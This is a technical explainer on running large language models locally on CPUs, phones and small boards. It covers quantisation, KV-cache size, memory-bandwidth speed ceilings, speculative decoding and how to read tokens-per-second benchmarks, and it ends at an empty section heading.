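# Running large language models on CPUs and edge devices: speed, quantisation and safety

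## What does it take to run a language model on your own device?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user types a question, the program produces an answer piece by piece. Most people use such a model over the internet, where servers in a data centre run by a company such as OpenAI or Google compute the answer and send it back. A laptop, a phone or a circuit board the size of a bank card can also run a model, provided that the model fits into the device's memory, and free software has made this fairly easy since 2023. *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) describes two groups with an interest in doing this: hobbyists with their own hardware, and organisations that need to keep their AI on their own premises.

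### Tokens, weights and the generation loop

A language model processes text in tokens, each on average about three quarters of an English word. Common short words are single tokens, while rarer words consist of several. The tokeniser, a small program that comes with the model, splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a number.

The model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. An 8B model has eight billion weights. To produce text, the program passes the tokens through the model's layers, a few dozen blocks of arithmetic that mostly multiply the incoming numbers by the weights. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text, and starts again for the next one. A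 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, so it takes about 400 passes.

A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can handle many of them in one pass. In decode, the model writes its answer, and the passes must run one after another because each new token depends on the one before it. The processor must fetch the weights from memory again on every pass, so a small device's writing speed usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

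Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention, a step inside the model's layers. For each token, a layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model works on a new token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and mixes in their values according to how well they match. The keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token of the prompt and the answer. If an 8B model has 32 layers and stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, one token needs 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, and a text of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 GB.

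With long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. According to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, the 12B version of Gemma 3, an older family of open models from Google, needs 7.2 GB for its weights at four bits per weight. The cache adds 0.8 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 25.6 GB for one of 128,000 tokens. Newer models are designed to keep the cache smaller. In Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that Meta released in August 2026, three out of four layers process only the most recent 2,048 tokens. The model also shares each set of keys and values among 16 parallel attention calculations, which cuts the cache's memory use by a factor of 16, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

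### How large a model is

The weights are usually the largest item, and their size depends on the number format. FP32 stores each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. FP16 has 16 bits, five of them for the magnitude and ten for the digits. BF16 also has 16 bits but divides them differently, with eight for the magnitude and seven for the digits, so it covers the same range as FP32 with less precision. Eight bits make a byte, and the size of an 8B model follows by multiplication:

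- FP32: 8 billion × 4 bytes = 32 GB
- FP16: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB
- BF16: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB

The 32 GB figure rarely matters in practice, because developers now usually release their models in 16 bits. Google lists 16-bit as the default precision for Gemma 4, its current open family. In *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, the software developer Willison (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as a 55.6 GB download, or about two bytes for each of its 27 billion weights. He also lists an exception, talkie, a 13B model trained on text from before 1931. Its base version is 53.1 GB, which implies about four bytes per weight, but its chat version is 26.6 GB. A claim that a compressed model is "eight times smaller" is therefore worth checking, since the comparison may be with an FP32 file that hardly anyone would have run.

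Even 16 bits per weight is too much for most personal devices. The usual remedy is quantisation, storing the weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. The copy of Qwen3.6-27B that Willison ran locally took up 16.8 GB, less than a third of the original. It used the Q4_K_M format, where the 4 stands for a nominal four bits per weight. Memory has to hold this file, the KV cache, the operating system and whatever else is open. Willison considers 32 GB of memory comfortable for an 18 GB build of Muse Glimmer, with plenty of space left for other applications.

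The amount of computation per token depends on how many of the model's weights are used for that token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. Qwen 3.6 comes in both kinds. The mixture-of-experts version, 35B A3B, has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and the dense version has 27 billion. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) found the dense version slower but more powerful, and recommends it.

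A mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token because it uses only some of its weights, but the whole model has to be loaded into memory because the next token may need different experts. Google estimates that Gemma 4 26B A4B, which activates 4 billion weights per token, needs 14.4 GB at four bits, while the 12B model in the same family needs 6.7 GB.

### The hardware

The CPU is the general-purpose processor that every computer has. It can run any model that fits into main memory (RAM), but it has far fewer arithmetic units than a graphics processor (GPU), which carries out thousands of multiplications at once. Gaming PCs have a GPU on a separate card with its own fast memory, but rarely enough for a large model. An integrated GPU sits on the same chip as the CPU and uses the main memory. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a part of a chip built for neural network arithmetic.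 Many recent phones and laptops have one. It uses little power, but programs must specifically support it.

Apple's current computers have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share, so the GPU can run models too large for a typical graphics card. Willison tests models on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory, an unusually large amount. Single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi are at the low end of the hardware range, with the processor, memory and connectors on one small, cheap board.

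Developers now design models for particular devices. Lacombe and Martins (2026) present Gemma 4 12B as a laptop model in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that it is meant for consumer machines with at least 16 GB of RAM. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, runs on a Raspberry Pi, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). The "E" stands for "effective" because the model has large lookup tables in addition to about two billion weights in the usual sense. The tables take up memory but need little computation. Google estimates that the model needs 11.4 GB of memory in 16 bits, 2.9 GB in four bits and 1.1 GB in a special format for phones.

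The company Liquid AI chose the architecture of its LFM3 models through an automated search that used measurements from 14 combinations of hardware and software. The hardware included two phones, a Raspberry Pi 5, two laptops and a Qualcomm NPU (Liquid AI, *Introducing LFM3*, 2026).

### From llama.cpp to one-click programs

The software llama.cpp made it popular to run language models locally. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it on 10 March 2023 as a compact rewrite, in C and C++, of the code for running Meta's Llama model. It needed no other software libraries, and one of its goals was to run well on computers without a GPU. Llama.cpp later gained support for GPUs and NPUs, so a model that runs in it today does not necessarily run on a CPU.

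In August 2023 the project introduced its current file format, GGUF. With earlier formats, adding support for a new type of model often made existing files unusable. A GGUF file holds the weights, the tokeniser's vocabulary and a labelled list of settings, so a user only has to download and open one file. People have since uploaded tens of thousands of GGUF files to Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models. The llama.cpp team joined the company in February 2026.

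Most users never deal with llama.cpp directly. Ollama and LM Studio both build on it. Ollama downloads a model by name and starts it, while LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. llama.cpp itself has also become simple to use. Its website gives a one-line command to install it and lists supported hardware from ordinary CPUs to data-centre GPUs. A second command downloads and starts a model such as Muse Glimmer, which the user can then chat with in a browser. Running a model on a phone takes even less setup. Willison ran Gemma 4 E2B on an iPhone through a Google app after a 2.54 GB download.

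The models have improved along with the software. Local models had disappointed Migdał until Qwen 3.6 appeared in the spring of 2026. Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, followed in August. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran it from a 17 GB file and got it to write working code and operate tools. He judged that a year earlier it would have competed with the best proprietary models, though he found it too slow for daily use. These are the impressions of two enthusiasts with expensive computers, but they fit the direction of the market, where small companies now compete to compress the same models further. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, from November 2026, announces a model based on Qwen 3.8 27B that takes up only 5.9 GB.

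The table lists some small open models available in late 2026. Google's figures are estimates of the memory needed to load each model, and the others are the sizes that developers or users report for a compressed version.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Compressed size | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | October 2026 | 1.7 billion | about 1 GB | Liquid AI |
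| Gemma 4 E2B | Google | April 2026 | 2 billion "effective" | 2.9 GB | Google |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | June 2026 | 12 billion | 6.7 GB | Google |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | April 2026 | 26 billion, 4 billion active | 14.4 GB | Google |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 27 billion | 17 GB | Willison |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 billion | 18 GB | Willison |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | PrismML | November 2026 | 27 billion | 5.9 GB | PrismML |

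It is hard to tell how many people run such models at home. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that the Gemma family passed one billion downloads in August 2026. But one user can download many files, and a company's servers may download the same model repeatedly.

### Three arrangements that people call "local"

The word "local" covers at least three situations, which differ in who controls the model.

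An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The user chooses the model file and the program that runs it, and can copy the file, keep an old version for years, or train the model further. Liquid AI advertises that a single GPU is enough to retrain any of its LFM3 models. With a typical llama.cpp setup, the prompts and answers stay on the machine.

Some phones and PCs come with a language model built in by the maker. Apple, for example, includes language models in its operating systems. The model runs on the device, but the maker chooses it, updates it and decides how apps may use it. The weights are stored on the device, but the owner does not normally handle them as a file. The model itself may be no different from a downloadable one. Google designed the small sizes of Gemma 4 with its Pixel phones and the Chrome browser in mind, and also lets anyone download the weights.

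A hospital or bank can **host a model itself** by running an open-weight model on servers it owns or rents, which its staff reach over the network. Hugging Face gives a command for running Muse Glimmer this way across four GPUs, using a server program called vLLM. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents Google's newest open health model for use in clinical tools, both on servers and on offline devices. For an employee, a self-hosted model is much like a commercial service with the employer as the provider, since the employer's technicians have the weights and the employee usually doesn't.

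Whether a model runs on small hardware is separate from whether its users have the weights. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is an open-weight model, but at 807 GB it is far too large for any laptop. Anyone who can pay for the servers can still alter it as freely as a hobbyist can alter a 1 GB model file on a Raspberry Pi. The owner of a phone with a built-in model generally cannot alter that model.

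## What limits the speed of a language model on a CPU?

On an ordinary CPU, memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. The weights take up gigabytes, but the CPU's caches hold only megabytes, so the CPU must read nearly all the active weights from main memory again for each token, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

### From memory bandwidth to tokens per second

Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A four-bit weight occupies half a byte, so each byte read from memory supplies enough weights for four operations. In *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, Poperszky (2026) estimates that a modern CPU performs about one trillion operations per second and that its memory delivers about 50 GB per second. Such a CPU could perform 20 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, but decoding requires only four per byte with four-bit weights, one in BF16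 and 0.5 in FP32.

Engineers call this kind of comparison a roofline model. *RooflineBench* (2026), which applies it to models on small devices, writes it as

P = min(P_peak, OI × BW)

where P is the attainable number of operations per second, P_peak the processor's maximum, OI the number of operations per byte and BW the memory bandwidth. In decode, OI × BW is the smaller value. Dividing it by the number of operations per token leaves a simple ceiling:

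maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Many desktop PCs have dual-channel DDR5-5600 memory. Each of the two channels makes 5,600 million transfers of eight bytes per second, which adds up to 89.6 GB per second. An 8B model on such a machine has these ceilings:

| Format | Bits per weight | Bytes read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 32 GB | 2.8 |
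| BF16 | 16 | 16 GB | 5.6 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 10.5 |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 20 |

The extra half bit in the quantised formats holds scale factors that the file stores along with the weights.

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights, but its speed depends on how many it reads for each token. For example, a model with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, takes up 19.7 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Each token needs only 1.7 GB of that, so the ceiling is 53 tokens per second, compared with 4.6 for a dense 35B model. If some of the experts have to stay on a disk, the disk's speed replaces the memory's speed in the formula. Poperszky tried this with a 30.9B model and a solid-state drive that delivered about 0.5 GB per second. Reading the selected experts alone took about 3.4 seconds per token.

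### What a long text costs

The program also reads the KV cache on every pass. Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions as the 8B model in the earlier cache calculation, so each token adds 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) to the cache in a 16-bit format.

A text of 4,096 tokens then needs 537 MB. Patel and Singh (2026) give the same figure for Llama 3 8B in their hardware review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. For a text of the same length, they give 2.1 GB for the older Llama 2 7B, whose attention calculations do not share keys and values.

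With 32,000 tokens of context, the cache of Llama 3.1 8B grows to 4.2 GB. A model at 4.5 bits per weight then has to read 8.7 GB per token instead of 4.5 GB, which lowers its ceiling on the example PC from 20 tokens per second to 10.3. In BF16, the same context lowers the ceiling proportionally less, from 5.6 to 4.4, because the weights are much larger. Quantising the weights makes the cache a bigger share of the traffic, and beyond about 34,000 tokens the cache is larger than the 4.5-bit weights. *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025) suggests quantising the cache as well. Storing it in eight bits would halve its size and raise the ceiling in this example to about 13.6 tokens per second.

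### Why prefill depends on arithmetic

In prefill, the processor can use each weight it loads for many tokens. With four-bit weights, a pass over n tokens performs 4n operations per byte of weights. On a CPU that can do 20 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about five tokens. Most prompts are far longer, so prefill is compute-bound, while decode is memory-bound. For Alibaba's Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

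An 8B model needs about 16 billion operations per token. A CPU that performs one trillion operations per second can therefore process at most 62 prompt tokens per second, so the user waits at least 32 seconds for a response to a 2,000-token prompt. Attention adds further operations, and their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Storing the weights in fewer bits does not reduce the number of operations, so it speeds up prompt processing (prefill) only on processors that do low-precision arithmetic faster.

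Adding a GPU or NPU can shorten prefill considerably, but its peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to decode speed. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on NPU rated at 40 trillion operations per second. The system generated only 6.9 tokens per second because the NPU module's memory could not supply data any faster.

### Why extra cores stop helping

More cores speed up decode only until they can take in data as fast as the memory delivers it. In *Elastic Gang*, Son (2026) measured this on a desktop PC with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 9800X3D and dual-channel DDR5-6000 memory, running a 7B model in Q4_0 format (4.2 GB) in an experimental operating system that Son had written. The model produced 4.4 tokens per second with one thread, 7.5 with two, 10.7 with four and 12.7 with eight. Each core can run two threads at once, but sixteen threads raised the speed only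 to 12.8.

Using too many threads can slow decode. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on an offline diagnostic system for clinics, reports that a processor with four cores and eight hardware threads decoded 7.1 tokens per second with four threads and 4.1 with eight. It attributes the loss to pairs of threads competing for the same core's arithmetic units. The best number of threads depends on the processor, so the system's installer times several options and keeps the fastest.

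Prefill can use more cores than decode. On the forum of the chip maker Ampere, lu_zero (2026) reported running a 35B mixture-of-experts model on a server with a 128-core Arm processor. Going from 32 threads to 96 raised prefill from 90 to 125 tokens per second, while decode fell from 7.8 to 7.3. llama.cpp has a separate thread setting for each phase, and another forum member recommended 80 threads for prefill and 20 for decode.

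Memory bandwidth alone cannot explain the slow decode, though the forum members blamed it. The model has about 2 GB of active weights at this precision, so generating 7.8 tokens per second takes roughly 15 GB per second, a sixth of the bandwidth of the desktop PC in the worked example. lu_zero later got 15.6 tokens per second from a larger file of the successor model, using a newer version of llama.cpp and keeping the program on one group of cores and the memory closest to them. On large servers, the software and the placement of data can matter as much as the memory's rated speed.

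Other programs on the same machine can slow a model far more than a poor thread setting. The threads have to wait for each other many times during each token (226 times in Son's engine), so if the operating system pauses one thread, all the others have to wait. When Son ran llama.cpp under Linux with eight threads and started 24 processes that kept the CPU busy, the 7B model's speed fell from 14.6 tokens per second to 0.2.

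### How well the formula matches measurements

The formula can be checked against Son's measurements on a PC with a plain CPU. The PC's memory has a nominal bandwidth of 96 GB per second, of which Son considers about 75 usable. At that rate the 4.2 GB model could reach 18 tokens per second. llama.cpp reached 14.6, which corresponds to 64 percent of the nominal bandwidth. At the same percentage, the worked example would run at about 13 tokens per second instead of 20. The formula does not apply to models small enough to fit in the processor's cache. A model with 135 million weights fitted into this processor's unusually large 96 MB cache and ran at 1,353 tokens per second, faster than main memory could have supplied its weights.

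Specialised hardware can get closer to the ceiling. In *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models*, Hu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 on a chip for small devices with a memory bandwidth of 64 GB per second. The 2B, 4B and 9B models, all with four-bit weights, reached between 78 and 83 percent of the ceiling. The largest file was 3.2 times the size of the smallest, and speed fell by a factor of 3.0, close to what the formula predicts. The researchers work for Sophgo, which makes the chip, and they tuned the software for it, so other devices may do worse.

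The formula is more accurate when memory is slow. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared Nvidia data-centre GPUs running 7B and 8B models. The L4, which has a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, used 81 percent of it, while the H100, which has 3,350 GB per second, used only 27 percent. The H100 read the weights so quickly that its speed was limited by the time the CPU took to launch each small calculation on the GPU. A laptop reads weights much more slowly, so fixed delays like this are usually a small part of the total time.

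The widest test is by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*. They wanted to predict a model's speed from the information in its GGUF file, so that users could run fewer speed tests before choosing a model. They used a MacBook Pro and a Mac Studio, both with Apple's M4 Max chip, and a PC with an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card. They ran the models on the GPU with llama.cpp, so the results do not directly cover plain CPUs.

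They collected 23 files and measured decode speed with no earlier text, after 4,096 tokens and after 16,384 tokens. For the prediction, they multiplied the file size by the share of weights that are active, added the KV cache, and divided the machine's bandwidth by the total. A correction factor for each machine and quantisation format came from one group of models. They then predicted the speed of model families outside that group, once counting only the active weights and once counting all of them:

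| Machine | Files in the test | Average error, active weights | Average error, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro | 4 | 13.1% | 49.4% |
| Mac Studio | 5 | 14.4% | 55.3% |
| RTX 5080 | 2 | 36.1% | 51.9% |

The result for the Nvidia card is weak evidence because it comes from only two files, but counting only the active weights gave the better prediction on all three machines.

The formula predicts the speed of dense models well without a correction factor, with an average error in the test of between 4 and 17 percent, depending on the machine. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to predict. Even after counting only active weights and applying correction factors, the average error was 20 percent on the Mac Studio, 23 percent on the MacBook and 52 percent on the Nvidia card. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models used to fit the factors, the predicted speed on the MacBook was 144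 tokens per second, but the measured speed was 81. A likely reason is that fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time when each token needs so little data. The 53 tokens per second in the worked example is therefore a looser upper limit than the 20 for the dense 8B model.

Every model slowed down as the text grew. At 16,384 tokens the median slowdown was 16 percent on the MacBook and about 8 percent on the other two machines. The formula sometimes overstates the slowdown. It predicted 27 percent for a four-bit Qwen3.5 9B on the MacBook, where the actual figure was 15 percent. In the two Gemma 4 models, most layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and a calculation that ignores this overstates the cache's size at 16,384 tokens by a factor of 11 to 14.

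The measurements also show that decode speed roughly follows memory bandwidth, while prefill speed roughly follows arithmetic speed. The Nvidia card has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the MacBook and was 2.2 times as fast in decode. It has 8.5 times the arithmetic speed and was 7.2 times as fast in prefill. But when Qiu and colleagues tried to predict prefill for individual models from arithmetic speed, the average error ranged from 19 percent on the MacBook to 108 percent on the Nvidia card, which they count as a failure. Users can estimate decode speed from a data sheet, but they need to measure prefill speed.

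### Redesigning the model and the program for CPUs

If the number of bytes sets the speed, a model and a program designed together might need fewer bytes, or might do other work during some of the waiting. Poperszky pursues this idea with a new program, CFLOW, and several new model designs. He argues that llama.cpp and similar programs use design choices from GPU software that do not suit a CPU.

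CFLOW stores the weights in small blocks that fit into the processor's cache, in the order the calculation uses them. In tests of single multiplications, this cut misses in the innermost cache about sevenfold on one machine, but made the multiplications only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast on another. Better ordering does not reduce how much weight data must come from main memory.

In the standard design, each layer needs the finished output of the layer before it. In Poperszky's new models, parts of a layer use results from one or two layers earlier, so the program can load some weights while it is still calculating something else. For a small test model, he calculates from the design, not from measurements, that the data each token has to wait for falls from 9.0 to 4.5 MB. The total amount of data stays the same, so the method cannot raise the maximum speed of a model that already fits into memory.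 It can help when the experts are stored on a disk. On a server with a fast drive, decoding was 1.07 times as fast with 32 threads and 1.68 times as fast with four. On a desktop PC with a slower drive, there was no consistent gain.

Poperszky set out eight claims and counts six as proven, several by the design of the file format alone. The tests disproved one claim, that the program would run faster if it told the processor in advance which data to fetch into the cache. In the full program, these fetch instructions took almost half of the decode time, and switching them off raised the speed of a 30.9B model from 2.6 to 5.0 tokens per second. Another claim, that a different order of the weights on disk would speed up reading, remained undecided because the drive's cache distorted the comparison.

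After one more improvement, CFLOW ran the 30.9B model at 5.9 tokens per second on a server CPU. llama.cpp managed 4.8 on the same type of server, but with a different model, the dense Qwen2.5-32B, a mismatch Poperszky points out. CFLOW's mixture-of-experts model reads 10.2 GB per token, while a dense 32B model at 4.5 bits per weight reads about 18 GB. Multiplying data per token by speed gives about 61 GB per second for CFLOW and 85 for llama.cpp, on a machine with a theoretical peak of 205. CFLOW was faster because its model needs less data per token, even though llama.cpp used more of the available memory bandwidth.

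Poperszky also writes that llama.cpp loads all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and discards most of them. Measurements by Qiu and colleagues contradict this, at least for Apple's GPUs. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 22.1 GB file, at 81 tokens per second on the MacBook. Reading the whole file for each token would require a bandwidth of about 1,790 GB per second, almost five times what they measured on that machine.

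The new designs also require training a model from scratch. Poperszky trained his on short children's stories to show that training works, so it is still unclear whether a useful model built this way would match a standard one in quality.

### Several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding works with existing models and uses some of the CPU's idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The target model can then produce several tokens each time the CPU reads its weights.

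*Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) explains why speculative decoding does not change the quality of the text. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p, the program keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps the whole draft, it gains one extra token, because the target model's pass has already produced the scores for the next position.

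For example, if the draft model chooses the word "cat" 60 percent of the time and the target model would choose it 40 percent of the time, the program keeps "cat" in two out of three cases, which brings it down to 40 percent. The replacement step gives the other 20 percent to words that the draft model chose too rarely. Chordiya compared about 9,200 tokens produced this way with as many from the target model alone and found no detectable difference.

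The speed-up depends on three quantities defined in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running draft models: the average number of tokens a round yields (τ), and the times taken by the check (v) and the drafting (d), both measured in normal decode steps. Decoding becomes τ ÷ (v + d) times as fast. In one of Chordiya's tests, a 0.5B model drafted four tokens at a time for a 3B model, and a round yielded 2.7 tokens. The check took 64 milliseconds, compared with 62.5 for a normal decode step, and the drafting took 34. With about 10 milliseconds of other work, the 3B model ran 1.57 times as fast as it did without drafting.

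Drafting more tokens at a time soon stops increasing the speed. The program kept the first drafted token 66 percent of the time but the fourth only 24 percent, because it can keep a token only if it kept all the earlier ones. The best result was 1.61 times the normal speed, with six drafted tokens.

Chordiya ran these tests on an Apple laptop, mostly on its GPU, and speculative decoding slowed three of the five combinations of models and software. In one of them, the draft model took 18 milliseconds per token, longer than the target model's 13.6. In another, a four-bit 7B model dropped from 23 to 12 tokens per second because llama.cpp's code for Apple GPUs read the weights again for every token in a short draft, so checking five tokens took almost as long as writing four.

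A device's gain from speculative decoding depends more on its spare arithmetic than on its overall speed. According to *Pando* (2026), Apple's M5 and Nvidia's RTX 5090 differ more than tenfold in peak arithmetic speed but have the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so they should gain equally. A plain CPU has a low ratio. Poperszky's figures imply that, with four-bit weights, it can check about five tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Older phones have a similar limit. *RVQ Position Aware Speculative Decoding for On Device Text to Speech* (2026) tested a speech model on an iPhone 12, where checking 16 tokens per pass made it 1.82 times as fast and checking 64 made it only 1.21 times as fast.

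The draft model also takes up memory and bandwidth. On a server, the draft model can be a heavily quantised copy of the target model. *EdgeXpert* (2026) points out that small devices already run the target at low precision, so a quantised copy saves little. The paper favours drafting with a small part of the target model itself.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding than dense models do, because the tokens in a draft may need different experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 8 of its 256 experts in each layer for a single token. Checking five tokens at once may require up to 40 experts per layer, so the program may have to read up to five times as much expert data as it would for one token.

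## What do tokens-per-second figures mean for a user?

A laptop that runs a model at 10 tokens per second may start answering almost at once or take minutes to start. The figure usually measures only decode speed, but the wait also depends on prompt length, prefill speed, and how much the model writes before the answer.

### How benchmarks measure speed

Many published figures for local models come from llama-bench, a test program that comes with llama.cpp. It times prefill and decode separately. The result labelled pp512 is the prefill speed for a 512-token prompt, and tg128 is the decode speed over 128 new tokens. According to the llama.cpp documentation, the program runs each test five times by default and gives the average and standard deviation. Its timings exclude tokenisation and sampling, the step that picks the next token from the model's scores.

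By default, tg128 starts without any earlier text, so it measures how fast a model writes at the beginning of a conversation. In one example in the documentation, run with a 7B model on a GPU, 512 tokens of earlier text lowered prefill speed by 12 percent and decode speed by 3 percent. The program can also time a prompt and an answer together, which is closer to ordinary use. Qiu and colleagues used the separate tests and point out that the results do not describe one complete request.

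Prefill figures can also be less stable than decode figures. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, repeated decode measurements varied by about 3 percent at most. On the Nvidia card, 29 of the 42 prefill results varied by more than 3 percent, and the worst by 39 percent. Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI inference on CPUs* (2026) proposes a repeatability scale that rates any variation above 5 percent as poor.

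Benchmarking tools define speed differently. According to Nvidia, GenAI-Perf excludes the time to first token from its average time per token, while LLMPerf includes it. If a device takes 10 seconds to process a prompt and another 10 seconds to write 100 tokens, GenAI-Perf's method gives about 10 tokens per second and LLMPerf's gives about 5.

CPU benchmarks have no shared standard, and hardware vendors often publish only their best results, according to Red Hat. For a fair comparison, a figure has to come with:

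- the model and its file format
- the length of the prompt, the answer and any earlier text
- the processor, the memory and the number of threads
- the program and its version
- the state of the device: whether the model was already in memory, how warm the device was, and whether it ran on battery

Even good sources omit some test details. The llama.cpp documentation shows a 7B model decoding 16.7 tokens per second on eight CPU threads, but it does not name the CPU. The choice of program can also greatly affect speed. Poperszky found llama.cpp 2.9 times as fast as vLLM on the same type of server CPU, with the same 32B model at about four bits per weight.

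### From speed to waiting time

A user can estimate the time for a complete answer from the two speeds:

total time = prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed + answer tokens ÷ decode speed

Most chat programs show each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading after prefill. Text that arrives faster than the user can read it does not improve the experience, according to *Andes* (2024), a paper on chat services. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites average speeds of 4.8 tokens per second for reading and 3.3 for listening. The reading speed is about 216 English words per minute. A decode speed of 5 tokens per second is therefore enough for someone who reads every word, but not for someone who skims or needs a finished piece of code.

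In a short chat, a laptop with a prefill speed of 80 tokens per second and a decode speed of 10 would process a 100-token question in 1.25 seconds. It would then write a 200-token answer in 20 seconds. The answer would take about 40 seconds to read, so the text would appear faster than the user could read it.

With a 4,000-token document, about 3,000 words, the user waits 50 seconds for the first word of the answer. A 250-token summary then takes another 25 seconds. If the program keeps the KV cache, a follow-up question about the same document starts much sooner, because only the new question needs prefill.

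The third case is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. At 10 tokens per second, a user waits more than eight minutes for the answer to begin if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Reading speed is not a useful benchmark here, since few users want to read the reasoning. Quantisation can also make the reasoning longer, which offsets part of the speed gain.

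Reasoning makes a model take longer to answer but can improve its accuracy. In *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.5 4B answered 78.8 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly without reasoning and 86.2 percent with it. The average time per question rose from 9.8 to 81 seconds, even at the speed of a data-centre GPU. The researchers then trained the model to predict from its internal state whether a direct answer was likely to be wrong, and had it reason only in those cases. This gave 85.7 percent accuracy in an average of 33 seconds. Several recent small models reason by default, so a user who wants a quick reply may have to switch reasoning off.

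Red Hat uses five standard combinations of prompt and answer length in its tests. On the example laptop they would take:

| Task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Wait for first token | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 512 | 512 | 6 s | 58 s |
| Summary | 2,048 | 256 | 26 s | 51 s |
| Writing code | 1,024 | 1,024 | 13 s | 1 min 55 s |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 8,192 | 512 | 1 min 42 s | 2 min 34 s |
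| Reasoning | 256 | 2,048 | 3 s | 3 min 28 s |

These times are somewhat optimistic for the long prompts, because both phases slow down as the text grows.

### What each speed is good for

Researchers disagree about how fast is fast enough, partly because they measure different waits. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. They consider models of up to about 3B fast enough for interactive use, but not the 8B and 9B models, which took well over 10 seconds for a short prompt and an answer of up to 100 tokens. According to the guidelines they use for comparison, delays of more than two or three seconds disrupt a conversation. But their times cover the whole answer, and a person needs about 20 seconds to read 100 tokens, so a slow model can still keep ahead of a reader once it has started.

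An agent, a program that lets the model carry out a task in many steps, cannot take advantage of this because each step has to wait for the complete output of the previous one. Suppose an agent on the example laptop takes 20 steps, and in each step it receives 1,000 new tokens, such as a web page or an error message, and writes 300. Prefill takes 250 seconds in total and decode takes 600, so the task takes about 14 minutes.

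That calculation assumes prefix caching, where the program keeps the KV cache of everything it has already processed. Without it, the model would reprocess the whole history at every step. Over 20 steps, that would be 267,000 prompt tokens, and prefill alone would take 56 minutes.

The next table gives the writing time alone at several decode speeds, with a rough judgement of what each speed allows:

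| Decode speed (tokens per second) | 300-token answer | 5,000 tokens of reasoning | Agent that writes 6,000 tokens | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 min 30 s | 42 min | 50 min | overnight jobs, sorting texts with one-word answers |
| 5 | 1 min | 17 min | 20 min | patient reading, spoken answers |
| 10 | 30 s | 8 min | 10 min | chat, short summaries, agents that work in the background |
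| 25 | 12 s | 3 min | 4 min | drafting and editing, short reasoning, simple agents |
| 80 | 4 s | 1 min | 1 min 15 s | regular reasoning, agents that a user supervises |

A fast decode does not make up for a slow prefill if the task involves long documents.

### Measured speeds on consumer CPUs

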